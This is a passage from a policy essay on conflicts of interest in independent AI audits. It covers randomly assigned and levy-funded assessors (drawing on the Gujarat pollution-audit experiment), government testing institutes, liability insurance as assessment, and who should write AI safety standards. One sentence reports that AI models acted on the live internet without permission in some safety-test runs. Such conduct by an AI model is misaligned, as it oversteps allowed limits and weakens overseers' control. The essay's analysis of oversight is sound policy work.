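Repeating an AI test is also harder than reopening a financial audit. An expert quoted by fathomai called repeatable tests "very, very difficult" because the systems can behave in so many ways and because an outsider depends on the developer for the necessary infrastructure. The developer may have replaced the model by the time the inspector arrives. To make repetition possible, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their procedures, evidence and reasoning, and to state in advance what result would count as a pass. The developer would have to keep a copy of the exact version the first auditor tested, with the same safeguards and settings.

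## Would it help if someone else chose or paid the assessor?

The Indian state of Gujarat already applied several independence rules to its environmental auditors. An audit firm could check the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the state could bar a firm that filed false reports. But each factory still hired and paid its own auditor, and auditors falsified readings on a large scale. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happened when factories no longer chose or paid their auditors, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their experiment is the best evidence that this change can make verdicts more honest.

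### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court created the audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. An auditor visits a factory three times a year, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution board. By 2009 factories were paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The board barely reviewed the reports because it did not believe them.

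The researchers took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit. Engineering colleges, which never audited these factories, repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

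The colleges also re-checked some factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The results were clearest for dust and soot from chimneys. The table shows how many readings fell just below the legal limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

| | Auditors' readings | Colleges' re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for dust and soot, while the re-checks found that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more honest under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from attracting better auditors.

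Factories under the new rules then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this effect, and limiting the influence of extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the board saved its harshest penalties for them. The board had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the factories in the year before the study.

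Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. A higher fee alone would not stop a factory from choosing a lenient auditor, and re-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to seek a reputation for leniency. An assigned auditor whose fee does not cover the measurements might still invent them. The evidence on individual parts is weaker than the main result because it does not come from randomised comparisons. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, and auditors whose work the colleges had recently re-checked became more accurate at factories under the old rules too.

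The experiment also had advantages that an AI scheme might lack. The law already set the pollution limits, so auditors did not help set the criteria, and another laboratory could repeat the measurements. An inspector could repeat a test of how often the hiring model shortlists women, but could not measure whether its developer manages bias "appropriately". Accuracy bonuses would be risky for such judgements, because an assessor could earn one by predicting what the second assessor would say. The researchers also chose the auditors and raised the money themselves, so the experiment did not test whether a government would run the lottery fairly or whether companies would accept a levy.

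A much larger study of factory inspections supports the same conclusion. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of companies that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, when they had audited the factory before, and when their team had less training. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) reports that auditors with more audit-specific training found significantly more violations, but those with higher educational qualifications did not. The study did not assign payers at random, so suppliers that paid for their own audits may simply have had better factories. Still, the training results suggest that changing who pays would not make up for an assessor who doesn't know what to look for.

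### Assigning the assessor and charging developers a levy

In the closest AI equivalent of the Gujarat scheme, a regulator would keep a list of qualified assessors, draw one for each developer and pay it from a levy on all developers. The Franken amendment, which Congress dropped, would have assigned credit rating agencies to issuers in a similar way, but each issuer would still have paid for its own rating.

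The levy would be affordable. If ten developers each needed a $2 million audit every year, the total would be $20 million. Even if they split the bill equally, a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in the Illinois law, would pay 0.4 per cent of its revenue. Participation would have to be compulsory, because otherwise a developer could avoid an assessor it disliked by refusing the audit.

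Letting a regulator choose the assessor creates a political conflict of interest. The assessor no longer needs to please the developer but does need to stay on the regulator's list, and a government eager for AI investment could remove the strictest assessors from it. Paying assessors through a levy does not prevent this, just as the PCAOB's guaranteed income did not stop the SEC from replacing most of its board. Choosing assessors by public draw and removing them only on a short, fixed set of grounds would help, because officials would have fewer decisions that politics could influence.

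The small number of assessors is a harder problem. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Suppose only four organisations can assess the most capable models, and two of them have recently sold services to the developer. The draw would be between the other two, and if the assessment required expertise in biological weapons that only one of them had, only that one could be appointed. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing firms from a pool according to their expertise. That would match firms to assessments better than a lottery, but would give the appointing official more discretion.

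In a market this small, the assigned assessor may also hope to sell the same developer something else, such as a test of its safeguards. Gujarat's auditors stayed fairly honest at assigned factories, but they sold their other audits to different factories. An AI scheme would need to bar assigned assessors from other work for the developer, at least for a year or two, which would further shrink the list of eligible assessors. Starting with hiring tools and other ordinary products would be easier, because more firms can assess them.

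### Testing by government institutes

A government could also employ the assessors itself. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, telecoms and finance. Public bodies did more of the work where risks were severe or poorly understood, where information was sensitive, where claims were expensive to verify, and where a few companies dominated the industry. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing the audit, gathering the evidence and judging it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and public bodies oversee the auditors.

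Advanced AI resembles aviation in most of these respects. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could check how a company governs itself and run tests that only require sending questions to a model. This division is reasonable, but the comparison only shows who audits each industry, not who does it better. Public inspection can also fall short. Gujarat turned to private auditors because its public inspectors had disappointed the court.

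A small number of developers is an advantage here, because one institute can examine them all. But Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees, as in nuclear safety. The British and American institutes would have to compete with AI companies for these people.

Public testers sometimes publish results that embarrass developers. In August 2026 the British institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted on the live internet without permission in 10 of 122 safety-test runs, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the American think tank CSIS. But the institute still depends on ministers for its budget and on developers for access. Stein and colleagues recommend funding such institutes through a mixture of public money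 and industry fees. If a law fixed the fees, developers could not withhold them and ministers would find it harder to cut the institute's funding. The institute would also need a legal right to test unreleased models.

### Letting customers or investors pay

Customers who pay for an assessment want to know what is wrong with the product before they buy it. But once one of them has paid, the others can benefit for free. Suppose 500 employers use the hiring model and an audit costs £100,000. Split equally, the audit would cost each employer £200, but each could save that by waiting for the others to pay. Keeping the report private would make people pay for it, as credit rating agencies did before photocopiers made reports easy to copy, but then the rejected job applicants could not read it.

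Large buyers could solve this by forming a club, and the factory study suggests that auditors chosen by the buyers might look harder than those chosen by the developer. But a clothing brand can usually find another supplier, whereas a company that wants the most capable AI has only a handful of developers to choose from. CSIS reports that even large companies accept contract terms from these developers that they would refuse from other suppliers. Such customers are unlikely to get their assessor access to training data or an unreleased model. Buyers of simpler AI products have more power because they can go to a competitor.

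Customers also care mainly about harm to themselves. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters won't pay much to find out whether the same model could help a stranger attack a hospital.

Investors have more money at stake, but their interests differ. A prospective buyer of a developer's shares wants an honest report, while an early investor hoping to sell wants a flattering one. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) raised the possibility that insurers or investors could force developers to undergo audits. An investor could make an audit a condition of investing and insist on approving the auditor, even if the developer paid. The article covered the launch of AVERI, a non-profit run by Miles Brundage that promotes independent audits. AVERI's own donors include AIUC, a certifier and insurer that would gain from more audits.

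### The case for making insurers the assessors

An insurer has a reason to be accurate that the other payers lack, because it loses money if it underestimates the risk. Suppose a developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $300 million of harm. The fair price for insurance, before expenses, is $6 million a year. An insurer that wrongly puts the chance at 1 per cent will charge $3 million and lose $3 million a year on average. An assessor working for the developer would keep its fee after making the same mistake.

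*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) builds a detailed proposal on this incentive. Gabriel Weil is a law professor and a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which republished the essay. He wrote it in response to plans, such as the FRONTIER Act, for licensed private assessors (IVOs). He expects developers to look for the most lenient IVO. A regulator could revoke the licences of lenient IVOs, but it would then need the expertise that governments hoped to do without by relying on private assessors. If a certificate also protects a developer from lawsuits, the developer has reason to do only what earns the certificate, rather than whatever reduces harm most cheaply.

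Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed ordinary rules of conduct. Neither task would require it to judge an AI model. The insurer would assess the developer with its own specialists or hire an independent evaluator, who would work for a client that loses money if the evaluation is wrong. The insurer could also monitor the developer during the policy and refuse further cover until the developer fixed a fault.

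Supporters of IVOs often cite the safety mark of Underwriters Laboratories, whose tests manufacturers now pay for. Weil replies that the laboratory earned its authority in the decades after 1894, when it answered to the fire insurers who had backed it. Manufacturers can pay for its tests today because a faulty toaster would usually injure the people who bought it, so buyers look for the mark. But much of the danger from advanced AI falls on people who never chose to use it. Weil prefers the example of American car insurers, who pay for injuries to pedestrians as well as drivers and fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

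Weil thinks the insurance must be compulsory because a company has little reason to insure against losses larger than everything it owns. Such a loss would bankrupt it either way, and the victims would bear the rest. Under compulsory cover, an insurer would pay part of that loss, and the developer would receive no immunity in return.

Insurers would set the premium from things they can observe, such as the computing power a developer uses, its test results and how widely it releases its models. They would charge more where the evidence was unclear, so a secretive developer would pay more. Each policy would cover a whole company for a year, but a major change, such as a new training run or the public release of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), would trigger a new assessment. Weil thinks Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to include all this.

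Weil's proposal addresses the payment conflict more directly than a ban on fees tied to results, because the assessor gains from being right. It already works for some of the market. According to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, smaller AI companies have bought insurance to reassure business customers, and must adopt the safeguards their insurers require.

### What an insurer would still get wrong

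The incentive does not extend to losses above the policy limit. Suppose the same developer has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $300 million expects to lose only $300,000 a year from it, so the premium would reflect 0.03 per cent of the expected harm.

CSIS notes that OpenAI reportedly has at most about $300 million of insurance cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, October 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

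Weil accepts that the premium would not capture such extreme risks. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of whatever the premium leaves out. He also suggests charging every leading developer a share of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American law does with nuclear reactors, and imposing punitive damages after near misses. His best reply is that many precautions prevent both small and large disasters. An insurer worried about an ordinary break-in would want better containment of a model, which would also help if the model did something worse. This is less convincing for a danger like help with a biological weapon, which might cause no insured losses until it caused an enormous one.

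Investors could supply more capital. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but they can lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. They would also want a good assessment, though someone would have to define the disaster in advance.

Insurers also have few past losses to learn from. Known AI losses range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged generative AI against nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. CSIS reports that generative AI failed three outright, including the test of whether insurers can learn what their customers already know, and had significant difficulty with five more.

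Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that every new risk lacks a loss history, and that testing an AI system to destruction is far cheaper than doing the same to a nuclear plant. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right, but reactors changed much more slowly than AI models do. Trout works for AIUC, although he did the research before he joined. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, would have the US government make insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does with terrorist attacks. These exercises would help insurers think about a catastrophe.

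Insurers also compete for clients, which is the objection most relevant to conflicts of interest. Suppose an underwriter wins the developer's business by charging $4 million for the policy that should cost $6 million. The insurer loses $2 million a year on average, but with a 2 per cent yearly risk of a claim, it has a 90 per cent chance of going five years without one. The underwriter may collect several bonuses before anyone notices the mistake. If only five or six developers bought this kind of cover, losing one customer would also hurt an insurer badly.

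Something like this happened with cyber insurance. CSIS reports that the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover more than on making their clients secure. In an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Schwarcz and Wolff explain that companies rarely had to report attacks and kept many of them quiet, so insurers could not tell how common or expensive they were. Trout points to recent improvements, such as continuous scanning of clients' systems, but concedes that insurers have sometimes reduced their legal costs by supplying lawyers who kept investigators from sharing their findings, even with the client. Because insurers want to pay fewer claims, they have a reason to make harm harder to prove as well as to prevent it.

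Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that insurance is unlikely to work without liability law, because a developer that owes its victims nothing has no liability to insure. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported in October that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. That could strengthen the case for insurance, but it leaves open who would pay.

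Insurance can also make developers more careless, since the insurer will cover the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance can still reduce harm overall when the buyer's reasons to be careful were already too weak. A developer is in that position if it is racing its rivals and could be liable for more than its assets are worth.

### Insurers are pulling back

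Most insurers are currently trying to avoid AI risks rather than assess them. Ordinary business policies still generally cover AI, because insurers wrote them before it was widespread. But by April 2026 American state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude it, and more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions during the year, according to CSIS. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG obtained permission for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. Specialist insurers do sell AI cover, typically up to $25 million or $50 million per customer.

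An insurer that excludes AI from its policies has no financial stake in whether a model is safe, and a law requiring developers to buy cover would not force anyone to sell it. One mistake in a popular model could also harm thousands of companies at once, so insurers cannot rely on most of their customers avoiding losses in a given year. CSIS wants governments to license IVOs so that insurers can find out what they would be insuring. Weil presents insurers as an alternative to IVOs, but the two could be combined if the insurer chose the IVO. The few IVOs able to do the work would then depend on a few insurers for their income, although those insurers would lose money if the IVOs were too lenient.

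A developer required to carry insurance might set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored using captives. A captive would move the assessment back inside the company, so the law would have to exclude captives or make them pass most of the risk to outside insurers.

Dattani (2026) and his AIUC colleagues Trout and Rune Kvist propose in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that the leading developers jointly own a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. A mutual needs only a few members, which suits this industry, and each would have reason to watch the others because it would help pay for their mistakes. But the companies under assessment would own the assessor. They would all save money if it required less of them, and if a catastrophe exceeded the mutual's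 funds, other people would bear most of the cost.

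## Who should write the standards?

A government could choose and pay every AI assessor and still get lenient verdicts, because an honest assessor must pass whatever a lenient standard allows. But the people who know enough to write a demanding standard mostly work for developers or assessors, who have a stake in what it requires. Some proposals would let these experts write the standard under government supervision, while others would give the job to a separate board.

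### The case for industry authorship

Developers and assessors see new failures first and soon learn when a test stops working. Governments are poorly placed to keep up. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier considers existing government systems unsuited to detecting the risks of highly capable models or judging developers' safeguards. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) defend voluntary standards, drafted by consensus in open committees, as the most promising "second-best" approach when practical constraints rule out the ideal one. They cite earlier digital technologies that such standards governed successfully.

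For similar reasons, Ball (2025) proposed a detailed plan in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety and security standards. A developer could opt in to one of these bodies, which would certify it and audit it every year. In return, victims could not sue the developer for harm that other people caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball expects the rival bodies to try out different methods, including AI systems that write tests and monitor developers. He also hopes competition will keep the rules from growing steadily more complex and expensive.

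The same private body would therefore write the standard and judge developers against it, and developers could choose the most lenient body. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose its legal protection. A careful developer would then avoid a body known for careless work. But the threat becomes less credible as more developers join the same body, because revoking its licence could expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. American prosecutors had a similar problem in 2005, when they settled with KPMG instead of indicting it.

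Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the American group that promotes private verification of AI by bodies it calls "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Freedman's *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations* traces the idea to the group's study of how the United States had governed earlier technologies when they were new. The Dispatch described California's SB 813 as the first major bill to take up the idea. Legislators later removed the legal protection the bill offered developers.

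A rival plan would create one private regulator, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American stockbrokers must belong to FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the SEC. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the head of Google DeepMind wanted such a body to vet advanced models before release. Days later, Claims Journal reported in *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) that the Trump administration was considering one too.

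In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) argues that industry can draft rules faster and with more expertise than an agency can, and that Congress has never let an agency pay the roughly $1 million a year a good AI engineer costs. He wants the proposed body's technical staff to draft the rules, with help from employees on loan from developers. A board would approve the rules, and a government supervisor would have the final say.

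### Public goals and private methods

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, trust industry less than Ball does, although an earlier version of their work inspired much of his plan. They object to governments leaving AI standards to organisations such as ISO. In the 1830s, engineers could write safety standards for steamboat boilers among themselves because everybody agreed that boilers should not explode, but people disagree about how much bias to tolerate in a hiring model or how much risk to accept for faster innovation. They see a "democratic deficit" when private experts who are not accountable to voters make these choices.

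In a system called regulatory markets, a government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators devise ways of achieving it, and the government licenses those whose methods work. Every company that makes or runs the cars must then hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one. One regulator might search the cars' data for signs of dangerous driving, while a competitor looks for a cheaper method. In theory they compete only on cost and efficiency, because a regulator that misses the government's target loses its licence. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so its clients wouldn't need a different regulator in each.

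The government would oversee perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would still need its own technical experts, and that private regulators might help their clients cheat. They cite the credit rating agencies and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which followed repeated official warnings that the American aviation regulator's oversight was inadequate. They concede that competition between private regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies made a particular kind of AI, as is nearly the case for the most capable models. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to hire a private regulator.

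### The case for a separate board

Those who profit from an assessment should not decide what passes. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that letting a business set the standards it uses is as unacceptable as letting it refuse an outside financial audit. The paper proposes an independent board, partly to prevent this and partly because written standards go out of date. ChatGPT's underlying model and the ways people could use it both changed in less than a year. When standards conflict or become obsolete, nobody has the authority to say which ones assessors should ignore. A permanent board could keep revising the standards.

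The board's main job would be to decide how auditors should work. It might, for example, require them to examine a company's safety culture as well as its model, and to report a serious fault even if the developer fixed it during the audit. Manheim and colleagues are less clear about whether the board should also decide what a model must achieve. They argue at one point that audits should inform the public and leave requirements to lawmakers, and at another that standard-setters should define tests a model must pass before its developer can continue work on it or release it.

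Manheim and colleagues want developers, auditors, regulators and the public, including people whom AI systems have harmed, to be represented on a standards board. The board might only publish standards, or it might also accredit auditors, run some tests itself and collect audit results. They deliberately leave its powers, funding and governance for a future coalition of developers, auditors, regulators and international agencies to decide. Developers and auditors would therefore help design a board that ought to be independent of them.

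Supporters of the proposed board acknowledge that it would not by itself prevent capture. One of their models, the American accounting standards board FASB, illustrates the danger, because its task force wrote the 3 per cent guidance that Enron exploited. A levy fixed by law, like the one that funds the PCAOB, would at least stop developers and auditors from withholding the new board's funding.

### Setting a danger threshold

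In the earlier example, a model gave useful help on 30 per cent of a set of questions about making a pathogen. Its developer had set the danger limit at 50 per cent. Suppose someone proposes a limit of 20 per cent instead.

No single group knows enough to write the standards. Biologists know which steps in making a pathogen are difficult, security agencies know who might attempt an attack, and developers and specialist evaluators know how to draw out a model's abilities. Even together they would struggle to identify the score at which a model becomes dangerous, because there are few attacks to learn from. They also have no special authority to decide how much extra risk the public should accept for the model's benefits.

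Developers gain from a lax limit. If a model would earn $100 million a month, a stricter limit that delayed it by three months would cost its developer $300 million in revenue. Assessors may gain from an elaborate test. Suppose it costs $100,000 to test a model by asking it questions, and $3 million to run a laboratory trial comparing volunteers who have the model's help with volunteers who don't. If ten models a year need testing, assessors would receive $30 million for the trials instead of $1 million for the questions. The trial might be worth the money because it measures whether the model really helps people, but an assessor who hopes to run it is a poor judge of whether it is.

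A regulator without its own testers could confirm that the assessor asked the questions and counted the answers correctly, but it could not easily tell whether they were the right questions. Whoever writes the questions can change the verdict without changing the limit. For example, a model that scores 30 per cent on a difficult set and 60 per cent on an easier one passes the first test because it stays under the 50 per cent limit, but fails the second.

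| Proposal | Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | Who writes the test? | Who checks their work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | A private body | The same private body | A commission that licenses the body |
| Hadfield and Clark | The government | A private regulator | A public licensing agency with expert advisers |
| Manheim and colleagues | Unclear: lawmakers or the board | Possibly the board | Undecided |
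| Thomas | An industry-funded body, if its supervisor agrees | The body's technical staff | The government supervisor |

Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government would ask for "high confidence" that a model does not make it easier for terrorists to produce certain toxins, and a group of experts would decide which testing companies met that requirement. Licensing these companies is harder than licensing a regulator of self-driving cars, because officials can count car accidents but hope never to observe a successful biological attack. They would have to judge the testing methods directly, which is much of the work that Hadfield and Clark wanted to delegate.

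In this case, it is probably best for a public body to set the acceptable level of risk and keep some secret test questions, while private assessors develop further tests. If a model did much worse on the secret questions than on an assessor's tests, the public body would know to investigate.

China has shown that a public authority can adopt precise limits quickly. A standard from a state-authorised body requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark note that nobody yet knows how these limits affect the quality or cost of the systems. The regulation behind the standard also requires loyalty to "core socialist values", so public control of a standard does not guarantee that it serves the public.

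### What accountancy has already settled

Shea Brown, who runs the assessment firm BABL AI, thinks much of this institution-building is unnecessary. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) points to ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for assurance of anything other than past financial information. It already covers independence, evidence and reporting. It also distinguishes between the organisation responsible for a system, whoever measures it, whoever commissions the assessment, the professional who gives the opinion and the people who rely on it.

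In Brown's view, the field lacks criteria specific to AI. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. An assessor could audit a claim that the hiring model's selection rates for men and women differ by less than a stated amount, but not a claim that the model is "fair". Assessors also need guidance on how many times to test a system that may give different answers to the same question.

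Brown's main evidence is the EU's audits of large online platforms, whose rules the European Commission based on ISAE 3000. He thinks the framework worked well and blames the difficulties on the lack of technical criteria. His company, BABL AI, had lobbied for this design, so he is partly defending its advice.

He is right that AI assessors do not need to reinvent rules on evidence and reports. Independence is less settled than he suggests, because ISAE 3000 lets the organisation under assessment commission the work, so the conflict of interest over payment remains.

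The rule-writing conflict arises in the part that Brown considers unfinished. Under ISAE 3000, criteria from a recognised body are presumed suitable. If developers dominate that body, an assessor can apply its lenient criteria and still follow the professional rules. When no recognised criteria exist, the assessor has to judge whether criteria developed for that one assessment are suitable, and may have helped write them. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told fathomai that she works with clients to define what counts as good "a hundred percent of the time".

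### Seats, votes and working hours

A committee could reserve seats for the public. FINRA is the best-known example. In 1996 the SEC found that stock dealers had undue influence over FINRA's predecessor and ordered changes, including independent public representation. FINRA's board now has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, according to Thomas.

In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let it reverse that balance. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, and could also form majorities on the nominating and regulatory policy committees. FINRA argues that its predecessor's sale of the Nasdaq market in 2006 removed some of the conflicts behind the 1996 order, and that SEC oversight and other safeguards would remain. The SEC may refuse, but the request shows that a public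 majority needs legal protection if it is to last after the scandal that led to it has passed.

A committee with balanced votes can still be dominated by the members with the most staff. Suppose a company employs five people full time on standards, for about 1,100 working days a year, while a consumer group can spare one person for 22 days. Each has one vote, but the company can draft fifty times as much text and answer every technical objection. FASB's consultations are similarly unbalanced, with industry groups supplying an average of 60 to 65 per cent of the responses, according to research that Hadfield and Clark cite. This is one reason to pay public representatives for their time and to fund engineers who can run tests and write amendments for them. The EU already funds trade union and consumer groups, but they have no vote on JTC 21, its AI standards committee.

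Money would reduce the imbalance without removing it, since a large developer can always hire more people. A better remedy would be to have permanent staff, employed by neither developers nor assessors, draft the standards and everyone else comment on their text. Thomas's plan goes part of the way, but employees on loan from developers would expect to return to them. Hadfield and Clark doubt that even a more open or balanced committee would solve the problem, because its members would still be making political choices without answering to voters.

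A stricter remedy would bar a firm from assessing against a standard it helped draft. AIUC, which writes its own standard and tests products against it, would have to give up one of those jobs. The ban would also stop an assessor from adding a requirement to sell the test for it. But most assessors would probably keep the paid work and leave the committee, giving developers even more influence there. The EU's AI Act takes the opposite approach by expecting certain assessors to take part in standard-setting. A workable compromise might let assessors submit evidence and comments in public, but not edit the text or vote on it.

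Publishing the drafting record would cost less. The record would list who proposed each change, their employer, their reason, and how every member voted. If a developer's employee had raised the danger limit from 20 to 50 per cent, outsiders could ask why. JTC 21's code of conduct currently keeps such information confidential. Allen and colleagues needed auditors' letters on proposed accounting standards to study whether auditors lobbied for their clients. Committee members might speak less freely on the record, or agree on changes before the meeting, so the record would not capture everything. Some details of dangerous tests would also have to stay secret.

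The finished standard should also be free to read. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 of ISO's AI standards, under a licence that forbade sharing the copies. The EU's highest court ruled in March 2024 that the public must have free access to European standards that help companies show they comply with EU law.

### Government approval

Industry can draft the rules while government officials keep the power to reject them. The SEC approves the PCAOB's standards this way, and the FRONTIER Act would require government approval of each licensed assessor's plan.

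A supervisor that can only approve rules cannot make an industry body write one it would rather avoid. Thomas would therefore let the supervisor demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the industry body failed to respond adequately. The first power resembles the federal energy regulator's power over the body that writes electricity grid standards, and the second resembles the SEC's power to change the rules of the bodies it supervises. He would also have the supervisor decide which developers belong to the AI body, because existing members could otherwise choose the membership to suit themselves.

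Thomas recognises that a supervisor under political control could misuse these powers, so he would give independent governors a majority on its board and let only the board remove its members. That would make the board hard for a president to capture, but voters would have no way to remove it if it grew too close to developers. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, Steele (2026) draws a narrower lesson from finance, that self-regulatory bodies can play a limited role but should not replace public oversight.

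Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) reported on 1 December that a stock exchange had filed a proposal of this kind with the SEC. The proposal would require annual independent examinations of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reports. SEC officials have long experience of reviewing exchanges' rules and could judge whether investors would find the reports useful. But Thomas considers the SEC unequipped to evaluate models for cyber or biological dangers, so it would need outside help to tell whether the examinations were strict enough.
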